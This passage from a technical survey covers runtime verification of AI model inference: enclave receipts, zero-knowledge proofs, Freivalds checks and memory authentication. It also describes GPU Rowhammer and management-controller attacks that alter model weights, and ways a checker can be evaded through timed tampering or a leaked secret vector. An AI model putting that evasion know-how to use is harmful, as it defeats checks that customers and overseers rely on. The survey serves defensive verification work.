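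The receipt covers the input and output but not the weights, because the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. Even the guardrail that used Llama Guard 3, one of two guardrails, reached the model through a relay, OpenRouter. The enclave can show that it contacted the genuine service. Allen and colleagues call this data integrity, and note that it establishes where data came from but not whether the data is correct.

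A signed receipt is a record of a computation. It would not count as runtime verification even if the model ran inside the enclave and it included a hash of the weights, because the program would still supply every value in the receipt. An attacker who exploited a bug in the program could get a genuine signature on an answer that no model had produced. A signed receipt may still be all a customer needs if the customer trusts the program.

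EQTY Lab, a startup, sells receipts of this kind as Verifiable Compute, a "cryptographic AI notary" that uses Intel and NVIDIA TEEs. (Allen and colleagues use the similar term "verifiable computing" only for mathematical proofs.) Morrison (2025), speaking for the company in the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, says the product adds "proof of governance, correctness, and computation" to ordinary attestation for 10% more computation. Its certificates link hashes of the data and code with a record of where the work ran and who ran it. In a demonstration on a medical-imaging model, the company verified benchmark results without rerunning the pipeline.

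Morrison describes hashing and signing but does not describe a step that checks the arithmetic or give a soundness error. An overhead of 10% is plausible for making records, but it is far below the overhead of any published proof that a large model's output is correct. In Morrison, "correctness" seems to mean that attested software recorded its own steps.

The product does help establish the time *t*. Hedera, EQTY Lab's partner, records a timestamp for each computation on a public ledger, which shows whether the receipt existed before a known security breach. If a thief steals a signing key in June, receipts with ledger entries from May remain credible. The ledger entry shows the latest time the receipt could have been created, and including a customer's nonce in the receipt would show the earliest.

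### A network card that watches the host

NVIDIA uses "runtime integrity" in yet another sense. Its DOCA Argus software runs on a BlueField network card and reads selected parts of the host's main memory. It identifies the host's Linux kernel, finds the list of running programs, and compares their hashes, command lines and connections with an expected profile. The software raises an alert if it finds an unexpected program or library.

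Argus observes the machine after loading, and an intruder who takes over the host does not automatically control the card, so it meets those two criteria better than a signed receipt does. However, NVIDIA describes nothing that reads weights in GPU memory or tests whether an output follows from an input. Argus can help identify a model from the hash of its container image (the packaged files it started from), but that is evidence about loading. If the operator's approved serving program ran a cheaper model, every program on the host could still match its profile.

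The method also conflicts with confidential virtual machines, because a network card normally cannot read their private memory. An operator may have to choose between hiding prompts from the host's devices and using one of those devices to detect intruders.

### Establishing trust in a GPU after boot

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses timing to establish trust in a running GPU that contains no secret key. The GPU was an A100, which has no TEE of its own.

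1. A trusted program in an SGX enclave on the server's CPU sends the GPU a checking program and an unpredictable challenge.
2. The checking program occupies all the GPU's processors and computes a checksum of its own code, starting from the challenge.
3. The enclave calculates the same checksum. It accepts the GPU's result only if the value is right and arrives before a cutoff.
4. The enclave and the GPU agree on an encryption key. The checking program then hashes the customer's GPU program so that the enclave can verify it, and runs it.

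Altered checking code should produce a wrong checksum or take too long. The unaltered code took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the cutoff was 0.4964 seconds. An attack that added one useless instruction to the loop took at least 0.4966 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds over the cutoff.

The tested version of SAGE had one defence turned off, which weakens this result. That defence has the checking program rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere. With the defence on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves an attacker spare time. A variant that restored full speed took the enclave at least 497 seconds to verify, and Ivanov and colleagues considered it impractical. They report a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% but no soundness error.

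SAGE checks which program runs on the GPU, but not whether that program's output is correct. The encrypted channel protects the weights and prompts on their way to the GPU. The trusted computing base still includes the GPU's driver and SGX, which the memory-bus attacks of 2025 broke. The enclave also has to repeat the check before every new GPU program. Each check takes about half a second, so a model that sends the GPU 185 separate jobs per token would need more than 90 seconds of checking per token, unless somebody combined the jobs into one program.

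### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince the customer that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) without revealing *W*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies three building blocks that recur in such proofs: commitments to the weights and intermediate values, lookup tables for functions that are awkward to express as sums and products, and the sumcheck procedure for the sums in matrix multiplication.

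To see how sumcheck works, suppose the operator has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that they add up to 10. The formula *f*(*a*, *b*) = 3 + *a* − 2*b* gives these numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and can also be evaluated at other values of *a* and *b*.

1. The operator sends *g*(*a*) = *f*(*a*, 0) + *f*(*a*, 1) = 4 + 2*a*. The customer checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 10.
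2. The customer picks a random number, say 5. The operator now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = *g*(5) = 14.
3. The operator sends *h*(*b*) = *f*(5, *b*) = 8 − 2*b*. The customer checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 14.
4. The customer picks another random number, say 7, and checks *h*(7) = −6 against the value of *f*(5, 7) that the operator reveals from its commitment.

An operator who claimed that the sum was 11 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the operator can escape detection in a round only if the customer's random number is the crossing point. With *q* possible random numbers and *n* rounds, the soundness error is at most *n*/*q*. Twenty rounds are enough for a sum of about a million terms. Matrix multiplication involves products, so the lines become curves, which can cross a few more times.

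Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime, and Sable draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The operator derives them by hashing the messages so far, so the proof requires no live exchange with a verifier and anyone can check it later. Solberg puts Sable's overall soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, under an idealised model of the hash function. This figure includes a factor of 2³⁰ for computing work a forger would have to do.

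Sable avoids the rounding problem by defining an integer version of the model, which the server must run, so the customer gets exact verification of a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched that of the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit versions on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

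| Criterion | Attestation every minute | Proof-of-Guardrail receipt | DOCA Argus | SAGE | Sable proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each computation | No | Yes | No | For each GPU program | Yes |
| Weights, input and output | No | Input and output | No | Protected in transit | Yes |
| Data after loading | Mostly no | Input and output | Host memory | GPU code | Through the result |
| Independent of the checked software | Partly | No | Yes | Except the driver | Yes |
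| Stated soundness error | No | No | No | No | 2⁻¹⁰³ |
| Numerical differences | No arithmetic checked | No arithmetic checked | No arithmetic checked | No arithmetic checked | Exact integers |
| Hardware key or verifier's equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the card is attested | SGX enclave | Verifier's computer |

Only the proof satisfies every criterion, because the customer can run the check on its own computer. Sable's proof is not strictly zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models.

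### What proofs cost

Proving is slow because the operator has to account for every intermediate value, and the arithmetic does not suit hardware built for low-precision numbers. The overhead has nevertheless fallen quickly. The figures below for zkLLM, an earlier research system, and the startup Attestable come from Xia and colleagues. FlashProve is Anthropic's system.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | GPU |
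|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens a second | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 | One H100 |

These figures are not directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, security level and what they prove. Attestable's figure comes from its own blog, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its results as alpha.

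FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the single token that follows. Its throughput of 111 tokens a second, achieved with batching, counts the tokens in these windows, so each window takes about 9 seconds of GPU time to prove. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a method that needs less computation and has the customer's computer check the server's calculations, reports that one FlashProve proof takes 58.8 seconds to generate and about 21 seconds to verify. FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply against a looser rule.

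Sable's proof covers the whole reply and costs 41–50 times as much as running the model. Solberg prices this at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or roughly $16 per million. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. Proving every answer makes little sense for an ordinary chatbot, but proving one in a thousand would add only 4–5% to the computing cost. The auditor would then have a 95% chance of catching an operator who swapped the model on about 3,000 answers. The server would still have to run the integer version of the model for every answer, and with 32 simultaneous requests that version generated tokens at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format.

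Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to remove this restriction by proving answers from servers that use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If this holds up for large models, operators would not have to change how they serve them. The evidence so far is limited. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is still unresolved.

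### Does runtime verification still need a root of trust?

One could argue that every runtime check depends on a root of trust. The operator could forge a check's result before it reaches the verifier, so the checker has to sign it. The signature is only as trustworthy as the signing key, which only a root of trust can protect.

This reasoning is sound for a checker inside the operator's own chip. Let ε be the soundness error of the check and κ the probability that the operator has obtained the key. The chance of accepting a false claim can then be as high as

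ε + κ.

If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰ and κ, the chance that the key has leaked, is 1%, the total is about 1%, and lowering ε further would barely reduce it. The attacks on CPU attestation keys suggest that κ deserves more attention than ε when the operator has physical access.

If the verifier owns the checking device, the device does not need to sign reports for the operator to pass on. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang compare two ways to record traffic between servers during training. The auditor can install and own a passive network tap, or the operator's cluster can use an attested network card, which is easier to deploy but weaker against altered firmware or a compromised supplier. They would eventually require the tap wherever the adversary is well resourced. The auditor still has to trust the tap's manufacturer and keep the operator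 from tampering with it. A root of trust inside the tap might help with that, but the auditor would have chosen it, and a key stolen from the operator's chips would be useless against it.

A mathematical proof needs no hardware key, because any computer can check it and it does not matter who delivers it. It relies instead on the security of hash functions or other cryptography, and on the checking program being free of errors, which cannot be taken for granted. According to Solberg, Anthropic has machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the programs that implement it.

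However, the proof does not cover device *D*. It shows that *y* follows from the weights and the input, but the operator could have done the calculation on any machine. This does not matter to a customer who only wants the right answer. An inspector who has to account for what particular chips did, for example under an international agreement, would also need evidence that ties the computation to a chip. If that evidence is a signature from the chip's own key, the inspector is relying on a root of trust again.

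## Checking that the weights in memory are the right ones

Checking only the weights takes less work than proving that a whole answer was computed correctly. A hash taken at loading is not enough, though, because the customer needs evidence that the weights still match the published commitment when the GPU reads them. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an attacker can change a running model on NVIDIA hardware, either by disturbing the GPU's memory cells or through the server's management hardware.

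### Bit flips in GPU memory

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The A6000 is a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and its 48 GB of GDDR6 memory sits in separate chips around the processor. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim and run ordinary programs on it, and the card's error correction had to be off.

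The attack flipped only eight bits in the parts of memory tested, but a single flip could ruin a model. The targets were five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, and one of them, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08%. A 16-bit floating-point number has a five-bit exponent, and changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can outweigh everything else in its layer.

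The result for ResNet50 is the worst of 50 attempts, each of which hit a different, randomly chosen weight, but eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Two of the four bit flips tested hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Random damage can disable a classifier, but *GPUHammer* does not show that an attacker could steer a language model towards a chosen answer.

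NVIDIA confirmed the problem. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the company advised customers to turn on system-level error correction.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) again used an A6000 with error correction off, but they flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can access. This gave an ordinary program read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, so an attacker could set weights to any value instead of damaging them at random. The researchers used this access to copy the weights of a running language model, and then to take full administrative control of the host. The attack worked even when the host's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, was on. NVIDIA told them that it might update its security notice.

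Error correction stopped both attacks, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) bypassed it in *GPUThor*. With error correction off, they found 72,000 to 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. They then turned error correction on for the A6000 and still took control of the host. The attacker needed permission to run programs on the card and about four days of preparation. Gaining access to memory then took less than two minutes. One version of the attack worked with the IOMMU on, and the other needed it off.

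The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction on. The experiments support this only for the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not offer error correction.

NVIDIA responded with a new security notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises the advice for its members. The advice is to combine error correction with IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where more assurance is needed. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, and OSG warns against treating error correction as a complete mitigation. According to The Next Web, the researchers plan to release their attack code on 15 November.

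Rowhammer attacks matter when someone other than the operator can run code on the GPU, such as another tenant or the author of a software package that the operator installed. An honest operator could then serve altered weights without knowing it. An operator who wants to deceive its customers doesn't need Rowhammer, because it can load other weights.

### Do the attacks work on data-centre GPUs?

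Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the H100. The two Toronto studies that tested a range of cards had these results:

| GPU | Memory | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | None found |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None found |
| A30 | HBM2 | None found |
| A100 | HBM2e | None found |
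| H100 | HBM3 | Not tested |

The results for GPUs related to the H100 are encouraging but do not prove that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100's memory might need more accesses before a bit flips, or might have a defence that their access patterns did not defeat. HBM2e also has error correction inside the memory chips, which could repair single flips unnoticed. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips showed flips after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000.

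*ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports laboratory evidence of a related weakness, in which activity in one row disturbs cells that share its columns. All four HBM2 chips tested had more flipped bits when disturbed this way than when left idle. However, the tests left cells without a refresh for one to four seconds, while GPU memory normally refreshes every cell at least once every 32 milliseconds. The result is evidence of a physical weakness in the chips, but it is far from an attack on a working GPU.

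Nobody has reported a bit flip on an A100. Some coverage of *GPUThor* still treats that GPU as an open question, because the paper argues that the takeover would also work on server GPUs with the same class of error correction. That argument assumes that the attacker can cause three flips close together.

Confidential computing helps against other tenants because it gives each GPU to a single confidential virtual machine, so an attacker outside that machine cannot place data next to the victim's in memory. It does not keep out hostile code that the operator has installed inside the virtual machine. Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential computing on GPUBreach as unknown.

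### Tampering through the management hardware

In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report on a demonstration by Eclypsium, a hardware-security company. Its researchers remotely altered the weights of a model running on an NVIDIA platform, and the model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Both demonstrations involved targeted changes, which *GPUHammer* did not achieve.

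The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the server's data processing unit (DPU) or baseboard management controller (BMC), and somebody must have disabled certain security settings. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Eclypsium says this takes less than a minute and that the model's user notices nothing. In summer 2026, the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities that would give an attacker a way in.

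NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Both points are fair. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. The demonstration mainly shows what a known weakness lets an attacker do when the memory holds a language model.

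The CNN report does not name the NVIDIA platform or the settings that have to be off. It also gives no success rate and does not establish whether the altered weights were in main memory or on the GPU. The attack does not depend on disturbing memory cells, so the absence of Rowhammer flips in HBM does not protect against it. Eclypsium says other manufacturers' hardware could be vulnerable too. A correctly configured confidential virtual machine should keep a DPU out of its private memory, but operators have to turn that protection on.

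### Error correction is not a security check

GPU makers include error-correcting codes (ECC) because memory cells sometimes fail by accident. The memory controller stores a few check bits with each group of data bits and uses them to correct errors. The A6000 is thought to store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. The code can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two.

A simplified example shows what happens when more than two bits flip. Suppose the memory stores the bit 0 as 0000 and the bit 1 as 1111, and something disturbs a stored 0.

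- If one bit flips, the memory holds 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the controller restores the right value.
- If two bits flip, it holds 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns. The controller detects an error it cannot repair.
- If three bits flip, it holds 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the controller "corrects" the data to the wrong value and treats it as a routine repair.

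Real error-correcting codes use far fewer extra bits, but they can fail in the same way after three flips. Lin and colleagues found this on the A6000 with ECC on, where they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it silently turned into a wrong value. That one silent error was enough to take over the host with the IOMMU on. When the GPU detected an error, it took about 10 milliseconds to stop the affected program, which went on using the corrupted data in the meantime.

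Stronger codes could correct more flips, but they would still use no secret. The controller calculates check bits for whatever data it receives, so if an intruder writes a false weight through the normal route, the controller gives it valid check bits. If the altered weights in Eclypsium's demonstration had been in ECC memory, the check bits would have matched them.

ECC is still worth turning on because it stops the weaker attacks, and the slowdown is acceptable: Lin and colleagues measured 3–10% in machine-learning tasks on the A6000. A sudden rise in corrected errors can also alert an administrator that someone is trying to flip bits, although GPUThor found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

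### Authentication codes, version numbers and hash trees

A message authentication code (MAC) adds the missing secret. When the chip writes a block of data to memory, it also computes and stores a short tag:

tag = MAC_K(address || version || data)

The key *K* never leaves the chip. On every read, the chip recomputes the tag and stops if it differs from the stored one. An attacker who changes the data without knowing *K* has to guess the new tag, and a guess at a 64-bit tag succeeds about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, however many bits were changed. The address is included so that an attacker cannot move a valid block to another place. Lin and colleagues write that MACs on the GPU's page tables could completely stop their exploit.

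Tags take up memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fills 70 GB, and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes would add 8.75 GB, leaving little more than 1 GB for everything else on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. One tag for every 4,096 bytes would add only about 137 MB. The chip would then have to read a whole 4,096-byte block to check any part of it, but this matters little for weights because the GPU normally reads them in long runs.

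The version number defends against replay. Suppose the operator discovers a dangerous flaw in its model and loads corrected weights at the same addresses. An attacker who had copied the old blocks and their tags could put them back, and without a version number the tags would still be valid. If the chip raises the version each time it writes a block, the old tags no longer match.

The chip then has to store the current version number of each block. A 70 GB model contains about 1.1 billion 64-byte blocks, so their version numbers won't fit in the chip's own protected storage. If they are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old version number along with the old block and tag.

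A hash tree, the structure behind Tinfoil's disk check, solves this problem. Let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of four groups of version numbers. The chip combines them in pairs until one value remains:

root = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

Only the root has to stay on the chip. To check the third group, the chip reads it, computes h₃, fetches h₄ and H(h₁ || h₂) from memory, and recalculates the root. An old copy of the third group gives a root that doesn't match the one on the chip, which the attacker cannot change.

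The tree slows memory access. A binary tree over a billion items has about 30 levels. A chip can cache recently used parts of the tree, but many reads still require extra hashes, and every write changes values all the way up to the root.

Even a perfect system of this kind shows only that the data is what the chip last wrote. A hostile driver with permission to write to GPU memory could load different weights, and the chip would give them valid tags. For the tags to support the operator's claim, the chip would have to check the weights against the published commitment at loading and then block further writes to them.

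### Designs that avoid the tree

General-purpose processors need all these version numbers because they cannot predict what a program will write next. A neural network uses memory much more predictably. The weights stay the same from one answer to the next, and the model's structure determines the order in which the accelerator writes its intermediate results.

Several research designs from 2022 use this regularity, including GuardNN and MGX from Cornell University and TNPU from KAIST in South Korea. In MGX, the accelerator computes each version number from information it already has. One number covers all the weights and changes only when somebody loads a new model. For intermediate results, the accelerator can derive the version number from its position in the computation. Since memory holds no version numbers for an attacker to restore, the design needs no hash tree. MGX also matches the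 size of the protected blocks to the amount of data the accelerator reads at once, which reduces the number of tags.

TNPU keeps one version number for each tensor, a block of values such as the weights of one layer. There are few enough tensors that all the version numbers fit in a small, fully protected region of memory, so the rest of memory doesn't need an integrity tree.

In the MGX simulations, conventional memory protection slowed neural-network accelerators by 28% on average, and MGX reduced this to 4%. The Cornell group built GuardNN on a reconfigurable chip and measured an overhead of about 3%, but that figure is for keeping data secret and doesn't include detecting changes. MGX's 4% is therefore the better guide to the overhead of checking weights in memory.

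These results are several years old and concern accelerators much simpler than an H100. A GPU runs programs that its designers have never seen, so the hardware cannot predict intermediate results in the same way. The weights are easier to handle because the software could declare them read-only regardless of which program uses them. Later academic work, such as SecureLoop from MIT in 2023, looked for ways to schedule a network's calculations so that the encryption and authentication circuits delay them less.

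On Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA instead relies on a firewall and the chip package to protect plaintext weights. This avoids the overhead of tags, but the GPU has no keyed way to detect a changed weight inside the protected region. *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) still lists integrity protection for GPU memory among the defences that manufacturers could adopt.

### Keeping up with the memory

The H100 can read its memory at up to 3.35 TB a second. To produce one token, a dense model uses every weight once, so a 70 GB model needs at least

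70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 seconds,

or 21 milliseconds per pass. A server can process many customers' requests in the same pass, but it still has to read all the weights each time.

If the GPU read the weights once to check them and again to use them, each pass would take at least 42 milliseconds and the model would run at half speed. Checking the data on its way to the arithmetic units instead would add almost no reading, but the checking circuits would have to handle 3.35 TB a second. A circuit that processed 64 bytes per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz would handle 96 GB a second, so the chip would need about 35 of them. That may be practical in a new design, but nobody can add these circuits to a GPU already in a server.

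Checking the weights from outside the GPU takes even longer. Copying them out over PCIe at 64 GB a second takes about 1.1 seconds, enough time for the model to complete 52 passes. Hashing them on a single CPU core at 2 GB a second would then take another 35 seconds.

Full checks take much less GPU time if they run less often. One 21-millisecond scan per minute would use only 0.035% of it, provided the GPU could hash as fast as it reads. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, which proposes hashing on the GPU, makes this approach look plausible. But if someone altered the weights just after one scan and restored them just before the next, both scans would miss the change.

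### Checking a random sample

Instead of scanning everything once a minute, the checker could examine a random 1% of the blocks in each pass. This means reading 0.7 GB, which adds about 0.2 milliseconds. If the sample is new each time, the chance of finding one wrong block within *n* passes follows the same formula as an auditor's random checks of answers:

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 300 passes this gives about 95%, and the passes take 6.3 seconds at 21 milliseconds each. An attack that alters many blocks is easier to catch.

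Sampling works well against Rowhammer because a flipped bit normally stays flipped until something rewrites that part of memory. But an attacker who can write to memory at will could restore the original value after a short time. The table gives the chance of catching a change to one block.

| Duration of the change | Passes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 21 milliseconds | 1 | 1% |
| 0.42 seconds | 20 | 18% |
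| 2.1 seconds | 100 | 63% |
| 6.3 seconds | 300 | 95% |
| 10.5 seconds | 500 | 99.3% |

Tampering during a one-sentence answer of 20 tokens would therefore escape detection more than four times out of five. An attacker might need even less time. A server can process a short prompt in a single pass, and it stores the intermediate results for use with every later token. If the weights were wrong during that pass, the stored results would influence the rest of the answer even after the attacker had restored the weights. Checking 1% of the blocks would catch this only once in a hundred attempts.

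Nobody has demonstrated an attack with such precise timing. Eclypsium's attack took up to a minute, and the published account does not mention restoring the weights afterwards. Repeating a brief change also raises the attacker's risk of detection, since 15 attacks of 20 passes each carry the same combined risk, 95%, as one attack of 300 passes. Sampling can therefore deter a campaign against many users, but it gives little assurance about a single important answer. A MAC check on every read avoids this gap because it checks the same data the GPU is about to use.

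As with sampled answers, these probabilities hold only if the attacker cannot predict the sample, so the software that picks the blocks must not run on a machine the attacker controls.

The checker also has to read the memory that the model uses. A hash tree over the weights would let a customer request a few random blocks and check them against the published root without having the whole model. But the operator could keep a clean copy of the promised weights in the server's 2 TB of main memory, answer every request from that copy, and run a model that needs less compute on the GPU. The blocks would still match the published root. To rule this out, the checker must observe the reads that feed the arithmetic units or test the results of the computation.

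Testing the results can also reveal tampering with the code that runs the model, which even a check of every weight on every pass would miss. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues left the weights alone and changed a single instruction in the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices on the GPU. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

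## Checking that the output follows from the weights and the input

Checking a matrix multiplication takes far less computation than repeating it, and matrix multiplication is most of what a language model does. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that put it at over 90% of the floating-point operations. A checker much slower than the GPU can therefore still keep up with most of the GPU's work.

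### Freivalds' check

Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns C. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to test whether C = AB.

1. The checker draws a random vector *r*.
2. It computes B*r*, and then A(B*r*).
3. It computes C*r* and accepts if C*r* = A(B*r*).

A correct C always passes, because (AB)*r* and A(B*r*) are the same vector. For example, if A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the GPU returns 51 instead of 50.

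With *r* = (1, 1), B*r* is (11, 15) and A(B*r*) is (41, 93), while C*r* is (41, 94). The second entries differ, so the checker rejects C. With *r* = (1, 0), B*r* is (5, 7), and both A(B*r*) and C*r* are (19, 43). The checker accepts the false product because the zero in *r* multiplies the column of C that contains the error. If the checker chose each entry of *r* to be 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, it would miss this error half the time.

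Drawing from more numbers makes a miss much rarer. Let D = C − AB. The check passes exactly when D*r* = 0. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry *d* in some row and some column *j*, and that row of D*r* equals

*d* · *r*ⱼ + (terms that depend on the other entries of *r*).

Once the other entries are fixed, only one value of *r*ⱼ makes this sum zero. Suppose the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*, which gives a finite field, where division by any non-zero number works. The checker picks *r*ⱼ from *p* equally likely values, and at most one of them hides the error. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/*p*, and *k* independent repetitions reduce this bound to 1/*p*ᵏ. With *p* = 2²⁴ − 3, the probability of missing a false product is at most about 1 in 17 million for one check and 1 in 280 trillion for two.

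The operator must not learn *r* before returning C. An operator who knew that *r* was (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C.

### The cost for one token at a time

Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes 8,192³ multiplications and about as many additions, or 1.1 trillion operations in total. Freivalds' check of the result multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 400 million operations, so the GPU does about 2,700 times as much work as the checker.

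This saving depends on having many columns to check. Let A hold the weights of one layer and let each column of B hold the data for one token. When a model reads a long prompt, B has thousands of columns. When it writes an answer, each request adds only one column per step. With a single request, B is one column *b*, and computing A*b* takes 67 million multiplications. Checking the result also requires multiplying A by a vector, so it takes no less work than redoing the calculation. If the server handles 32 requests together, the checker does about 1/32 of the GPU's work.

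The weights stay the same from token to token, however, so the checker can do the expensive part in advance. It draws a secret vector *s*, computes *s*A once, and stores the result. When the GPU returns *c* as its value for A*b*, the checker tests whether

*s* · *c* = (*s*A) · *b*.

This takes 16,384 multiplications, about 4,100 times fewer than computing A*b*. In the small example, let *s* = (2, 1), so that *s*A = (5, 8). For *b* = (6, 8), the right side is 94. The left side is also 94 for the correct result (22, 50), but it is 95 for the false result (22, 51). *s* must stay secret, because an operator who knew it could return the false result (23, 48), which also gives 94.

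The stored vector ties the check to particular weights. If the checker computed *s*A from weights that match the published commitment, a GPU that uses other weights will fail the check unless they happen to give the same result for this input, or a wrong result passes by the one-in-*p* chance. The checker never needs to read the GPU's memory. The check can detect weights that were altered for a month or for a single 21-millisecond pass, as long as the checker tests an affected pass.

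### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses this idea to split a neural network's computation between an SGX enclave and an ordinary GPU beside it. The enclave holds *s* and the precomputed vectors, sends each matrix multiplication to the GPU, checks the result, and does the remaining calculations itself.

Tramèr and Boneh tested image classifiers, including VGG16, MobileNet and ResNet variants. The arrangement raised throughput 6 to 20 times compared with running everything in the enclave. The precomputed vectors also took much less memory than the weights, with VGG16 needing 36 MB instead of 550 MB. But in their comparison an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even the fastest checked configuration reached no more than about 40% of the GPU's normal speed.

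The enclave can also hide the customer's data from the GPU. It adds a random vector *u* to the input *b* and sends only the sum. The GPU returns A(*b* + *u*), and the enclave subtracts A*u*, which it computed in advance, to get A*b*. The enclave can use each *u* only once, so it has to prepare a supply of them. This protection reduced the speed-up to between 4 and 11 times.

The enclave can reuse *s*, but the chance of missing a wrong result grows with each check. Over a million checks, a 1 in 17 million chance per check could grow to 6%. A second secret vector would reduce the total to about 4 in a billion. The weak point is the enclave, which has to keep *s* secret. Attackers with physical access extracted secrets from SGX in 2025, and an operator who extracted *s* could falsify results that pass every check.

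### Rounding and the layers in between

The 1/*p* guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally round after each step. C*r* will therefore differ slightly from A(B*r*) even when the operator is honest, so the checker has to accept any difference up to some tolerance. An error can then pass for a range of values of *r*ⱼ rather than just one, and errors below a certain size always pass. In the small example with *r* = (1, 1) and a tolerance of 0.5, an operator could change the 50 to 50.4 every time and still pass the check.

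One such change may be harmless, but a large model multiplies hundreds of matrices for every token. An attacker could make small changes in each layer that all push the answer the same way. The tolerance limits each change but not their combined effect on the answer.

Tramèr and Boneh avoided the problem by using whole numbers. They multiplied every weight and input by 2⁸ and rounded to the nearest integer, which kept all the values below 2²⁴ and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Graphics processors that multiply 8-bit integers can do something similar for language models. A sum of 8,192 such products is at most about 134 million, which fits in 32 bits, so the matrix multiplication involves no rounding and the order of addition doesn't change the result. As with the Sable proof system, the operator has to promise and serve an integer version of the model.

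Freivalds' check also does not cover the nonlinear steps between multiplications, such as activation functions, normalisation and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. The check works because multiplying by A and then combining the results gives the same answer as combining first and then multiplying. The nonlinear steps do not have this property, so the checker has to compute them itself. They took about 1.5% of the computing time for VGG16 on a single CPU thread.

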